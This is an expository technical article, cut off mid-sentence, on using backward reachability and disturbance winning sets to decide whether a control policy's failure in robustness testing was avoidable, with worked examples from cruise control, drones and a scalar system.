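# Backward reachable sets and disturbance winning sets for testing the robustness of control policies

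## What the method computes and why testers use it

A control policy, or controller, is a rule that chooses how a machine acts from moment to moment, such as how hard a car brakes or which way a drone tilts. Testing a policy for robustness means finding out whether it still meets its requirements when conditions it doesn't control, such as wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers, turn out badly. Testers use backward reachability to check whether such a test is fair. The computation starts from the states that violate a requirement and works back to every earlier state from which bad enough conditions would make a violation inevitable under any policy. No policy could be sure of passing a test that starts from one of those states, but if a policy fails from any other state, some other policy would have passed.

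### The vocabulary of a control test

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed or at a safe distance behind the car in front, illustrates the parts of the problem. In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) describe the state with three numbers: the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the gap between them. The policy sets the control input, which is the force at the wheels. The disturbance is the acceleration of the car ahead, which the policy cannot control. The dynamics are the equations that give the next state from the current state, the control input and the disturbance. In discrete time they are written x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where x is the state, u is the control input and w is the disturbance. A policy, a starting state and a sequence of disturbances together determine one trajectory, the sequence of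 states the car passes through.

Both inputs have limits. In this model, the car ahead brakes at no more than 0.97 m/s² and accelerates at no more than 0.65 m/s², and this range is the disturbance bound. The safety requirement defines an unsafe set, the states that the following car must never enter. Here the set contains every state in which the gap is under 4 metres or shorter than the distance the following car covers in 1.7 seconds.

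Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, define falsification as finding a trajectory that runs from an allowed starting state to an unsafe one under a given policy, and verification as proving that no such trajectory exists. Verification is much harder. A single bad simulation disproves safety, as Mitchell points out in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, but a proof has to cover every possible trajectory, and a continuous system has infinitely many states. A search that finds no failure therefore does not verify the policy. Yang and Ozay regard falsification as more practical when the policy contains a neural network or solves an optimisation problem at every step. Many falsification tools treat the whole system as a black box and run a random or guided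 search over starting states and disturbances until they find a failure.

### A crash that no policy could prevent

The problem is that testers can nearly always find some way to make a policy fail. Chou and colleagues start with the requirement "do not crash", which is easy to write down and trivial to falsify by having a very slow car cut in just ahead of a fast one.

The paper's vehicle model illustrates how little such a crash reveals about the policy. The car has a mass of 1,462 kg and a maximum braking force of about 11,480 N, which slows it by some 7.9 m/s². Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s when another car pulls in 20 metres ahead at 5 m/s. Even if the other driver never brakes, the gap shrinks by roughly 25 metres under full braking before the speeds match, so every policy crashes. With 40 metres of room, full braking avoids the collision, but a policy restricted to the model's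 passenger-comfort limit of about 4,300 N still hits the car. Whether a crash was avoidable depends on the forces available to the policy as well as on where the other car appears.

A tester could rule out crashes that no controller could avoid by hand-picking a minimum distance or a minimum speed for the cut-in. Chou and colleagues ask whether testers can derive such limits systematically and tell, after a crash, whether any controller would have avoided it. They use the term "interesting corner case" only for a starting state and a disturbance that lead to a violation, together with a certificate that the violation was avoidable.

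### Three sets of states

The certificate comes from a game. At each step, the control side sees the state and picks a control input, then an opponent picks a disturbance within the bound, and the system moves to its next state. The opponent wins if the state ever enters the unsafe set. Treating disturbances such as wind as an opponent's choices accounts for the worst case that the bound permits.

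The **disturbance winning set** consists of the states from which the opponent can force a violation whatever the control side does. It includes the unsafe set. Its complement, the **robust safe set**, consists of the states from which some policy can meet the requirement against every allowed disturbance. For a requirement that must hold forever, control theorists call this the maximal robust controlled invariant set. The game determines both sets, regardless of which policy is being tested. The **policy failure set** is defined for one given policy and consists of the states from which some allowed disturbance makes that policy violate the requirement.

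In an example from Mitchell's comparison, a point moves to the right at one unit per second and can steer up or down at up to one unit per second. An obstacle ahead of it extends two units above and below the centre line. The states from which a collision is inevitable form a triangle in front of the obstacle, with its tip on the centre line two units out. From the tip, the point has two seconds to climb two units, which is just enough. If a crosswind can push the point up or down at half a unit per second, steering at full speed against the wind gains only half a unit per second, so the triangle extends to four units. The obstacle and this longer triangle together form the disturbance winning set.

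A policy that always steers up starts one unit below the centre line and five units short of the obstacle. In still air it climbs five units and passes well clear. Against a steady downward wind it climbs only two and a half units and hits the obstacle half a unit below the top. A policy that steered down from the same place would need to lose only one unit of height to avoid the obstacle, and could lose two and a half even against an upward wind, so the start lies outside the triangle and the failure was avoidable.

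A start at the same height but only one and a half units from the obstacle lies inside the triangle, where the right wind can defeat any policy. In still air, though, a policy that steers down avoids the obstacle. Yang and Ozay note that a start in the disturbance winning set guarantees a violation only if the disturbance responds to the particular policy's moves. A pass from such a start may therefore be due more to the wind than to the policy.

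The states can be pictured as nested regions, with the unsafe set in the middle. The rest of the disturbance winning set surrounds it and contains states where the system has not yet violated anything but the disturbance can force a violation whatever the controller does. A lecture diagram by Mitchell (2007) labels this second region "uncontrollably unsafe" and everything beyond it "safe (under appropriate control)". Testing a single policy requires a third region, outside the disturbance winning set, from which that policy can fail although another would not. Beyond this third region, the policy succeeds against every allowed disturbance.

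The policy failure set always contains the disturbance winning set, because from any state in the winning set the disturbance can force failure against every policy, including the one being tested. The remaining states in the policy failure set are avoidable failures. They can be unevenly distributed. For example, the policy that always steers up has a long tail of avoidable failures below the centre line and few above it. A better policy can reduce the avoidable failures, but no policy can shrink the disturbance winning set while the dynamics and the limits on both inputs stay the same.

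In pursuit games, the surface between the two players' winning regions is called the "barrier". According to *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game*, the state can cross it only if one player acts suboptimally. Testers can use this to find where a policy went wrong. If a trajectory starts in the robust safe set and ends in a violation, it crossed the barrier at some step, where the policy chose an input it should not have chosen.

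Testers also have a practical reason to compute the disturbance winning set before looking at any policy. Finding the policy failure set directly requires working backward through the policy as well as the machine, and even an approximation can be very hard when the policy is a large neural network. The disturbance winning set depends only on the dynamics, the limits on the inputs and the requirement. Yang and Ozay stress that the computation required does not grow with the complexity of the controller, and once testers have the set, they can use it to judge any number of controllers for the same machine.

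Exact sets often cannot be computed, and Chou and colleagues note that cautious approximations of the two winning regions leave a gap between them, containing starting states for which testers cannot tell whether a failure was avoidable. The basic game also assumes that the control side knows the state exactly, which real sensors do not allow. Yang and Ozay show the effect of this assumption in a toy system of six numbered states, of which only state 6 is unsafe. State 5 inevitably leads to state 6, and states 1 to 4 form the robust safe set. With noisy observations, one of their controllers fails from state 4 and another from state 3. Each failure is avoidable on its own, because some controller survives that start, but no single controller is safe from both states without better sensors.

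### Two meanings of "backward reachable set"

The term "backward reachable set" has two nearly opposite meanings. Both refer to the earlier states that lead to a target set, but Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025) explain in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* that the meaning depends on what the target represents. If the target is a goal, such as a parking bay, the set contains all states from which the control can steer into the target despite the worst disturbance. If the target is an obstacle, the set contains all states from which the system cannot avoid entering it, whatever the control does. Below, the term has the second meaning unless stated otherwise.

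Many authors call the goal version maximal and the obstacle version minimal because, as *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) explains, the control makes the set as large as possible in the first case and as small as possible in the second. Wetzlinger and Althoff found the existing names inconsistent, so they named their sets after the order of the logical quantifiers instead. Their "AE" set, for the obstacle, contains the states where *for all* control inputs *there exists* a disturbance that brings the system into the target. Their "EA" set, for the goal, contains the states where *there exists* a control input that brings the system into the target *for all* disturbances. In the toolbox tutorial in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), the user states whether the control minimises or maximises the computed function, and the wrong choice produces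 a plausible picture of the other set.

Mitchell uses "reach set" for the states from which trajectories reach the target at exactly a specified time, and "reach tube" for the states from which they reach it at any time up to then. Safety analysis requires the tube, because the reach set for a late time can omit states whose trajectories enter the unsafe region and leave it before that time.

The disturbance winning set is a tube, over a horizon that may be infinite, because combining the sets computed for each separate time can miss states from which entry is inevitable. For example, a vehicle might be 100 metres from a short flooded stretch of road, unable to stop or turn and able only to vary its speed between 10 and 20 m/s. Every choice of speed eventually takes it through the water, so the tube contains its present state. But at any single instant, some choice of speed would put the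 vehicle elsewhere, so none of the single-time sets contains that state. Mitchell proves that for inevitable entry the union of the single-time sets always lies inside the tube and may be smaller, because the control can adapt to a time fixed in advance but may be unable to avoid the target at all times.

*A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* (Mitchell, 2020) proposes the term "robust controlled backward reach tube" for systems with two opposed inputs, modeled on the term "robust controlled invariant set". Researchers had been using "reachability" alone for systems with no inputs, one input or two opposed inputs. Mitchell had earlier introduced a special notation to distinguish these cases, but it was cumbersome and could not appear in titles. *A Second-Order Reachable Sets Computation Scheme* (2022) uses a close variant, "robustly controlled backward reachable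 tube".

Testers can misread the word "controlled" in the tube's name. In Mitchell's example, two identical vehicles move at constant speed with a limited turning rate. A pursuer tries to cause a collision by bringing them within a set distance of each other, while an evader tries to keep them apart. The tube contains the states from which the pursuer succeeds, so "controlled" refers to the pursuer. For someone testing the evader's policy, the pursuer is the disturbance, and Mitchell's tube is the disturbance winning set.

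### Where the ideas come from

Mitchell describes his two vehicles as a version of the homicidal chauffeur, a pursuit game between a car and a pedestrian that goes back to the mathematician Rufus Isaacs. Isaacs developed the theory of such games at the RAND Corporation. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, lists his *Games of Pursuit* under 1951 and the first of his papers on differential games under 1954. *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) discusses the mathematical definition of a differential game, in which two players with opposed aims steer one continuously moving system.

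Control engineers reached the same structure by studying feedback control under uncertainty. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, looked for feedback control that guarantees that the state of an uncertain system stays in a specified region despite disturbances. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, asked when such a guarantee can last forever. His formulation requires only the set of values that the disturbance can take, not their probabilities. He showed that if feedback can keep the system in a region forever from at least one state, there is a largest set of such states, which is the robust safe set under an older name. He also found that in some systems a state can be safe for every finite number of steps but not forever, and he gave a compactness condition that excludes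 this.

The study of such regions became its own field, which Blanchini (1999) surveyed in *Set invariance in control*. Its central fact, as given in the software guide *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, is that a system can satisfy its constraints at all times under bounded disturbances if and only if its state lies in a robust controlled invariant set. In *Infinite Horizon Safety Controller Synthesis through Disjunctive Polyhedral Abstract Interpretation*, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan approached that set from the disturbance's side. They computed "disturbance invariants", sets whose complements are controlled invariant, and proved that a smallest one exists. Their aim was to build controllers, while Chou and colleagues used the same kind of computation to test existing ones, including an open-source driving package.

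## Specifying the requirement, the model and the disturbance

Before computing anything, a tester has to specify which states count as a violation, how the machine moves and which disturbances can act on it. The disturbance winning set depends only on these choices, so an error in any of them affects the judgement of whether a failure was avoidable.

### From a performance metric to an unsafe set

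A requirement often starts as a performance metric, a number that measures how well the machine is doing. The tester turns it into an unsafe set by writing the metric as a function of the state and picking a threshold. The unsafe set contains every state where the metric is on the wrong side of the threshold.

Chou and colleagues took their cruise-control requirement from an ISO standard and checked three thresholds of different severity: a 1.7-second time headway, a 4-metre gap and a zero gap, which means a crash. If h is the gap and v is the following car's speed, the conditions are h − 1.7v ≥ 0, h − 4 ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres breaks the headway rule, which requires 34 metres, but is far from a crash. Below about 2.4 m/s, the 4-metre rule is stricter than the headway rule.

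One controller can have very different failure rates under the three thresholds. In runs that started on the edge of the robust safe set, a simple proportional controller let the gap drop below 4 metres every time, broke the headway rule in 16% of runs and crashed in 8%. So in most of these runs, the car was moving at under 2.4 m/s when the gap fell below 4 metres.

The threshold also affects what the certificate covers. Chou and colleagues computed a single robust safe set for the combined requirement and used it for all three thresholds. Any start in that set is winnable for each threshold, because a policy that always keeps the required gap never crashes. Outside the set, a short headway may be inevitable while a crash is still easy to avoid, so a tester who wants to know whether a crash is avoidable has to compute another set.

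Some methods avoid the second computation. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) scores a whole trajectory by the lowest value the metric takes along it, so the score is negative exactly when the trajectory violates the requirement at some time. The value function gives this score for every starting state when both sides play optimally. If the metric is the gap, the states with a value of at least 4 are those from which some policy can always keep a gap of at least 4 metres, and the states with a value of at least 0 are those from which some policy can avoid a crash.

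An unsafe set can also contain states that aren't dangerous. Chou and colleagues, in their lane-keeping problem, allow a car to drift 0.9 metres from the centre of the lane, since American lanes are about 3.8 metres wide and cars about 2 metres. They also limit the sideways speed, the heading error and the turning rate, partly for comfort and partly because their equations hold only for small values. They count lane departures separately, because exceeding the other limits may mean only that the ride was uncomfortable or that the model no longer applied.

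### Deadlines and running totals

Some requirements depend on time as well as the machine's current state. A robot that must reach a loading bay within 50 steps may be doing well if it is still on its way at step 10, but it has failed if it is in the same position at step 50. Yang and Ozay add a clock to the state, z(t+1) = z(t) + 1, which starts at zero. The unsafe set then has two parts. One contains the unsafe positions at any clock reading, and the other contains every position outside the target once the clock has reached the deadline. They work backward from each part separately. From the second part, they go back only through positions outside the target, so that a trajectory that reached the target early doesn't count as late.

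In the example, a point that can brake has to reach a strip by a deadline, and an obstacle blocks the middle of the strip. In a typical run under random disturbances, the point arrives on time. In the failure that was found, false position readings keep the controller switching between left and right until the point is too close to get around the obstacle. The controller then brakes and avoids the obstacle but misses the deadline, so a test that checked only for collisions would have passed this run.

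The same construction works for a quantity that accumulates over time. To require that a drone stay within an energy limit, the tester adds a running total c to the state, with c(t+1) = c(t) + the energy used in step t, and marks every state with c above the limit as unsafe. The energy used in a step must depend only on the current state, control input and disturbance, because otherwise these would not determine the next total. The state doesn't need to include a sum that only the controller uses. For example, some of the cruise controllers that Chou and colleagues tested add up past speed errors and act on the total, but the requirement doesn't depend on that total.

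Each added state adds a dimension. On a grid with 100 values per axis, the three-state cruise-control model has a million points, and adding a clock or a running total raises that to 100 million. Yang and Ozay report that their implementation with polytopes, which are sets with flat faces, hardly works beyond four dimensions, so it could handle this model with a deadline or an energy budget but not both. The backward phase of their deadline example took 182 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a similar problem without a clock. The deadline example ran for 50 steps rather than 15 and used a slower controller, so these times don't isolate the effect of the clock.

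Adding a clock to the state can require less computation than adding other variables, because neither player affects it and a computation that works backward from a fixed deadline can count its own steps. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) let the value function depend on time as well as state, which covers deadlines, moving goals and moving obstacles. For the task of reaching a goal without hitting anything on the way, they score each possible arrival time by the smaller of two numbers, how far inside the goal the system is at that time and its smallest clearance from obstacles until then. The trajectory's score is the highest of these scores, and it is positive exactly when the system arrives in time with no earlier collision.

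The control side of the game can use the current time and the running total. A missed deadline therefore counts as avoidable if a policy that uses the current time would have met it, even when the policy under test has no access to the time.

### What the game assumes

The computation requires the **open-loop dynamics**, meaning the function f before a controller closes the loop. Yang and Ozay call a system "gray-box" when the tester knows f but not the controller. Without f, a tester can still search for failures by simulation but cannot work backward to certify that they were avoidable. If f is wrong, the computation still runs but produces the wrong sets.

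Both inputs need limits. A wind of unlimited strength could blow a drone into a wall from any distance, so the disturbance would win from every state. Conversely, if a cruise-controlled car could lose any amount of speed instantly, almost no state would be lost before the violation itself. The theorems also require the input sets to be compact, which for sets of numbers means bounded and including their endpoints.

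In continuous time, the dynamics must be regular enough that a starting state and two input signals determine exactly one trajectory. Hirsch and colleagues assume that the state's rate of change grows at most linearly with the size of the state. Without this assumption, a trajectory can reach infinity in finite time. For example, if dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1, x becomes infinite at time 1. They also assume that the rate of change is locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any bounded region, the rates at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Without this second assumption, several trajectories can start from the same state. For example, if dx/dt = 2√x and x starts at 0, x can stay at 0 or grow as t². Earlier work often assumed more. Fisac and colleagues required the rate of change to be bounded everywhere, which strictly excludes even dx/dt = x.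 In discrete time, f gives the next state directly, so these problems don't arise.

The game also assumes that the control side has access to the exact state. If no policy with perfect information can guarantee success from a state, no policy with noisy measurements can either, so the disturbance winning set remains valid when sensors are noisy. However, a state in the robust safe set may become unwinnable for the control side, so "avoidable" then means avoidable by a policy with access to the exact state.

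Finally, the control chooses its input in each step before the disturbance responds. Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova (2024), in *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets*, note that this order gives the disturbance an instantaneous informational advantage, although it still cannot see future control inputs. Suppose a point moves by u + w in each step, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and has to stay inside a corridor. A disturbance that acts second can always push the point at least one unit off centre, so the corridor must extend at least one unit to each side. If the control acted second, it could keep the point on the centre line by cancelling every push. Shorter time steps reduce this difference. Fisac and colleagues note that the order doesn't change the outcome in their continuous-time model, where the control and the disturbance enter through separate terms.

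These assumptions place few restrictions on the policy. It may be a lookup table or a neural network, it may switch abruptly from hard left to hard right, and the tester doesn't need its code. But it must respect the same input limits as the control side of the game, because a policy that could brake harder than the game allows might avoid failure from states where the computation finds failure unavoidable. When Chou and colleagues tested an open-source driving package from the start-up Comma AI, they scaled its gas and brake commands to the forces of a mid-sized sedan and clipped them to the comfort limits.

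The policy must also not receive information about the disturbance in advance, but Comma AI's lane-keeping module does. The disturbance in the lane-keeping game is the curvature of the road, and the module receives the shape of the next 50 metres, which is 2.5 seconds ahead at the model's speed of 20 m/s. A policy with this preview might reliably stay in its lane from a state where no policy without it could.

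### Choosing the disturbance bound

The disturbance bound matters more than any other modelling choice, and physics often gives little basis for choosing it. For example, an engineer who has measured how hard a car brakes still has to decide what limit to assume for the braking of the driver ahead.

In the cruise-control model, the car ahead brakes at no more than 0.97 m/s², although the following car's brakes can deliver 7.9 m/s². Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 35 metres, and the policy may brake no harder than the comfort limit of about 2.9 m/s². Ignoring drag, the following car needs about 68 metres to stop. The car ahead needs more than 200 metres under the model's bound, so a crash is easy to avoid. If the bound allowed the car ahead to brake at 7.9 m/s², it could stop in about 25 metres. The following car would then have only 60 metres to stop, so every policy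 would crash.

If the disturbance bound is too large, hard but winnable states appear unwinnable, and testers skip them or excuse failures that a better policy would have prevented. If it is too small, the tests miss real failures. With a bound of 0.97 m/s², for example, no test includes an emergency stop, and if a crash happens during one, the robust safe set is not evidence that a policy could have avoided it.

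The disturbance bound can vary with the state. In Yang and Ozay's model of two cars approaching an intersection, for example, the disturbances cannot push a car backward. The bound also doesn't have to be right everywhere. In continuous time, a trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. Fisac and colleagues proved that if a policy can keep the state inside a set under the assumed bound, some policy can still do so under the real disturbances as long as, on the set's boundary, those disturbances stay within the bound. Testers should therefore check the bound most carefully at the edge of the robust safe set.

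#### Estimating the bound from data

Fisac and colleagues estimated their disturbance bound from flight data so that a quadrotor drone could learn to fly without crashing. Their model predicts the drone's vertical acceleration for each thrust command, and the difference between the observed and predicted acceleration measures the disturbance at that state. They fit a Gaussian process to these measurements, a statistical model that estimates the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance at every state, including states the drone has never visited.

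The bound at each state is the mean plus or minus z standard deviations, where z depends on the probability p with which the bound should contain the true disturbance. For a single disturbance and p = 95%, z is 1.96. With two independent disturbances, z rises to 2.24 because both must lie within their bounds. The bounds are narrower where the drone has collected more data.

The probability applies to one state at a time, so a 95% bound is not 95% certain to hold along the whole edge of the safe set. Raising p helps, but Fisac and colleagues warn that a value close to 1 may leave the safe set small or empty. The data also describe only the conditions that the drone has met. When the researchers turned on a fan, creating a disturbance new to the drone, it could hit the ground even while following a robust safety policy. It stayed safe when the software compared new measurements with the model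 during flight and moved the drone away from the disturbed region. A tester who takes a wind bound from logs of calm days has the same problem and will get no warning of it without such a check.

#### The largest bound that a policy can withstand

A tester who can't justify any particular bound can instead find the largest bound under which some policy can still meet the requirement. Verhagen and colleagues compute this for requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "be in region A at some time between seconds 3 and 4". Their algorithm starts with a bound that is too large, works backward from a goal and checks whether the resulting set covers the whole region the vehicle must start from. If it doesn't, the algorithm shrinks the bound slightly and tries again. For a task with several stages, the stage that tolerates the least disturbance limits the whole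 task.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle that a current pushes ten times as hard from the side as from the front. The vehicle could complete its inspection task in two ways. One tolerated currents of up to 0.3 m/s along each axis, and the other only 0.15 m/s. The limiting stage of the better option required the vehicle to stay inside one region for half a second while the current pushed from the side. The final leg alone would have tolerated 0.5 m/s. The computation reduced the bound in steps of 0.05 m/s and took 93 seconds.

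Some policy can handle 0.3 m/s, but the method may underestimate the true maximum, so a policy might also exist for stronger currents. The result also depends on the shape of the bound, which here is a square that grows equally in all four directions.

The same quantity can be defined for a single controller as the largest disturbance bound under which it always meets the requirement. Comparing the two bounds shows how much more disturbance another controller could handle. If a controller for the underwater vehicle began to fail in currents of 0.1 m/s, the tester would know that another controller could handle currents three times as strong.

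### When the model differs from the machine

Testers usually compute with a model that is simpler than the real machine, so a failure in the model might not occur in reality. Yang and Ozay address this by adding a third, **neutral player**, which represents the terms the simple model omits. This player favors neither side, and its values are whatever makes the simple model agree with the real system.

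It picks two values in each step. The value p stands for omitted terms that depend only on the state and the control input, and q stands for terms that also depend on the disturbance. The disturbance therefore knows p when it chooses w, but not q. If f is the real system and g the simple model, the two must satisfy this condition:

*for every x and u there is a p in P such that for every w there is a q in Q with f(x, u, w) = g(x, u, w, p, q)*

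P and Q are the sets of values p and q may take. In Yang and Ozay's algebraic example, the real system is f = x + u + w + log(x) + u² + u·cos(w), and the simple model is g = x + u + w + p + q. The neutral player sets p = log(x) + u² as soon as the control input u is known, and q = u·cos(w) after the disturbance w is chosen.

To work backward safely, the tester includes a state only if, for every p, some disturbance w leads into the target set for every q. Any failure found this way also occurs in the real system. By the condition above, one allowed value of p matches the real system. For that p, some w reaches the target for every q, and one of those values of q makes the two models agree exactly. The same w therefore takes the real system into the target, and repeating the argument at each step covers the whole trajectory.

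However, using the simple model makes the tester miss some failures. Suppose the current state lies between 1 and e (about 2.72), and u and w lie between −1 and 1. Then p can be anything from 0 to 2, and q anything from −1 to 1. From x = 1 with u = 1 and w = 1, the simple model's next state can be anywhere from 2 to 6, while the real next state is about 4.54. If states of 2 or more are unsafe, the tester can certify the failure. If only states of 4 or more are unsafe, the real system still fails, but this choice of w doesn't prove it in the simple model.

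To show that a failure was avoidable, the tester instead has to treat p and q as extra disturbances and find a policy that succeeds for all of their values, because only then does the policy's success carry over to the real system. Some states may remain undecided after both computations.

Yang and Ozay used p for air drag in their intersection model, because drag depends on the square of the speed and would otherwise complicate the backward computation. Chou and colleagues made no such allowance when they tested Comma AI's software on a simplified car model, and they caution that their results may not reflect how the software performs on a real car.

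### Whether a worst-case opponent is realistic

Wind gusts aren't selected to be the worst possible for a controller, and few drivers are trying to cause a crash, so one could object that a game against a perfect opponent has little to do with ordinary use.

Fisac and colleagues justify the worst-case assumption by arguing that a policy that is safe against an optimal opponent is also safe against every weaker one. The bound on the disturbance, rather than the game, determines how harsh that opponent can be. If the bound permits only gentle braking, the worst a driver ahead can do is brake gently, and if the bound is zero, there is no opponent.

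The objection also applies only to failures labelled unavoidable. If some policy can withstand the worst-case disturbance from a given state, it can also cope with ordinary conditions from there, so a failure that starts there was avoidable. But an unrealistically strong disturbance makes states look hopeless when a decent policy would nearly always survive from them, so the test labels too many failures unavoidable.

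The defence is weaker when a failure depends on timing. A bound limits the disturbance at each step but not the pattern it forms over many steps. Yang and Ozay found a failure of a standard linear controller in which the disturbance and the sensor noise had to follow a special periodic pattern over 115 steps. Every value was within its bound, but random weather would be unlikely to produce that sequence.

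Testers can exclude the most abrupt patterns by moving part of the disturbance into the state. The cruise-control model already treats the speed of the car ahead as a state and only its acceleration as a disturbance, so the opponent can't cut that car's speed from 20 m/s to 5 m/s in a single step. A tester can likewise make wind speed a state and limit how fast it changes, though this adds a dimension to the state. The game still contains no probabilities, so the share of tests that a policy fails doesn't estimate how often it would fail in use.

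## Computing the disturbance winning set in discrete time

Once a tester has fixed the unsafe set, the dynamics and the limits on both inputs, a short recursion finds the disturbance winning set. It starts from the unsafe set, D(0), and adds every state from which, whatever the control does, some allowed disturbance leads into D(0). The enlarged set, D(1), contains the states from which the opponent can force a violation within one step. Applying the same rule to D(1) gives D(2), which covers violations within two steps, and so on. In the form that Yang and Ozay use, with U and W for the sets of allowed control inputs and disturbances, the rule is:

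*D(k+1) = D(k) ∪ {x : for every u in U there is a w in W with f(x, u, w) in D(k)}*

The disturbance winning set D is the union of all these sets.

In the recursion, "for every u" comes before "there is a w", so the disturbance is chosen after the control and can depend on it. This order can change who wins. Suppose a cyclist has to pass a barrier on the left or the right, and an opponent can block one side. The opponent always wins if it can wait until the cyclist has committed to a side, but if it has to block a side in advance, the cyclist takes the other one.

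Replacing "for every u" with "for the u that the policy picks at x" gives the policy failure set instead.

### A worked example with one state

An example is a system whose state x is a single number and whose next state is 2x + u + w. The control u lies between −1 and 1, the disturbance w lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the state is unsafe when it is more than 2 away from zero. Without any inputs the state doubles at every step, so the control has to keep pushing it back toward zero.

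The system is symmetric, so we only need to follow positive states. Near the boundary, the best control is −1 and the worst disturbance is 0.2, which makes the next state 2x − 0.8. This exceeds 2 if x exceeds 1.4, so D(1) contains every state more than 1.4 from zero. The next state exceeds 1.4 if x exceeds 1.1, so D(2) contains every state more than 1.1 from zero. Further steps move the boundary to 0.95, 0.875 and 0.8375, and it tends to 0.8.

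At exactly 0.8, the control can just keep the state from rising. The state doubles to 1.6, the control lowers it to 0.6, and the worst disturbance returns it to 0.8. From any higher state, the excess over 0.8 doubles at every step under the worst disturbance, even with maximum control. Starting from 0.85, the state goes through 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 to 2.4, so the violation occurs at the fifth step.

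The same calculation works for any disturbance bound d. To keep the next state within b of zero against every disturbance, the control has to bring 2x + u within b − d of zero. It can do this if x is within (b − d + 1)/2 of zero. The boundary stops moving when b = (b − d + 1)/2, which gives b = 1 − d. After k steps the boundary is at 1 − d + (1 + d)/2ᵏ, so its distance from the limit halves at each step.

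For small disturbances, an error in the assumed bound moves the boundary by the same amount. If the true bound is 0.2 but the tester assumes 0.3, the tester wrongly excuses failures that start between 0.7 and 0.8.

The result is far more sensitive near d = 0.5. The control can bring 2x + u within b − d of zero only if b is at least d, because otherwise the disturbance alone can push the state out of the interval. Since b tends to 1 − d, the robust safe set is nonempty only if d is at most 0.5. At d = 0.5 the set still runs from −0.5 to 0.5, because the control can set u = −2x, and the disturbance then moves the state at most 0.5 from zero.

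At d = 0.51, the opponent can win from every state. Even from zero, it can drive the state through 0.51, 0.53, 0.57, 0.65, 0.81, 1.13 and 1.77 to 3.05 in eight steps. A tester who overestimates the disturbance bound by 0.01 would therefore excuse every failure, including those from states where a good policy could have avoided failure forever.

*On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets of Robust Controlled Invariant* (Liu and Ozay, 2022) analyses the general scalar system, in which the state grows by a factor α instead of 2. If α is greater than 1 and the unsafe states lie far enough out, the boundary tends to (control limit − disturbance bound)/(α − 1). The robust safe set is empty unless this limit is at least as large as the disturbance bound. Equivalently, the disturbance bound must not exceed the control limit divided by α, so the faster a system diverges by itself, the less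 disturbance any policy can handle.

### Why the complement is the robust safe set

For the complement of D to be the robust safe set, the recursion must never add a state from which some policy can stay safe forever, and it must eventually add every other state.

We can prove by induction that the recursion never adds a state from which some policy can keep the system safe despite every disturbance. Let K be any set of safe states in which some policy can keep the system despite every disturbance. K does not overlap D(0), because its states are safe. Suppose K does not overlap D(k). From each state in K, some control keeps the next state in K, and therefore outside D(k), whatever the disturbance does, so the recursion adds no state in K to D(k+1). By induction, K does not overlap D, so the complement of D contains every such set.

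The other half can fail because, although each state outside D has, for each k, a control that keeps the next state outside D(k), this control may differ from one k to another. Suppose a drone can load any whole number of batteries before take-off, each battery lasts one step, and the drone crashes when the last one runs out. The drone can stay up for any finite number of steps by loading that many batteries, so the recursion never adds the starting state, even though no choice of batteries keeps the drone up forever.

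In *Infinite Time Reachability*, Bertsekas excludes such cases with a compactness condition. For every k from some step onward, the pairs of a state and a control that keep the next state outside D(k) against every disturbance must form a nonempty compact set. Then, for any state outside D, the controls that work at successive steps form a nested sequence of nonempty compact sets, which must have at least one control in common. That control keeps the next state outside every D(k), so the same argument applies to the next state, and so on indefinitely.

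Unless the robust safe set is empty, the condition holds in two cases. The first is when there are finitely many safe states and controls. The second is when the disturbance is a separate added term, the rest of the dynamics are continuous, and the safe set and the control set are both compact. The scalar example qualifies because its safe set and control set are closed intervals, but the drone example doesn't because it allows infinitely many battery loads. Yang and Ozay assume throughout their work that the complement result holds.

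If the condition fails, the states in D are still lost, but some states outside D may be lost too, and a tester would wrongly call a failure from one of those states avoidable. This problem doesn't arise when the requirement covers a fixed number of steps. A 50-step test needs only D(50), which is exact and doesn't involve a limit.

### How fast the recursion converges

If D(k+1) equals D(k), no later step can add any states, so D(k) is the exact disturbance winning set. This must happen when there are finitely many states, because every earlier step adds at least one. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) proves this result for finite systems whose dynamics preserve an ordering of the states.

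With continuous states, the recursion may never stop, as in the scalar example, where the boundary keeps moving by ever smaller amounts. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) surveys the known cases for linear systems that the control can steer to any state. Without disturbances, the recursion stops if the constraints are unions of boxes in suitable coordinates, but it generally doesn't stop with the more common polytope constraints. The sets still converge in Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other, but the tester can't tell from this result how many steps are enough.

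If the computation stops early, at step k, the opponent can still force a violation from every state in D(k). Given more steps, it may also be able to do so from states outside D(k). In the scalar example, the boundary after four steps is at 0.875, so a state of 0.85 appears safe, but the opponent can force a violation from it in five steps.

One remedy is to run a second computation from the inside. Liu and Ozay start with a small set in which some control can keep the system forever, and work backward to every safe state from which the control can reach that set despite the disturbance. Each enlarged set has the same property, so the tester can stop at any step and still have a set of winnable states. In the scalar example, the states within 0.2 of zero form such a set, because the control can cancel the state and leave only the disturbance. The two computations close in on 0.8 from both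 sides:

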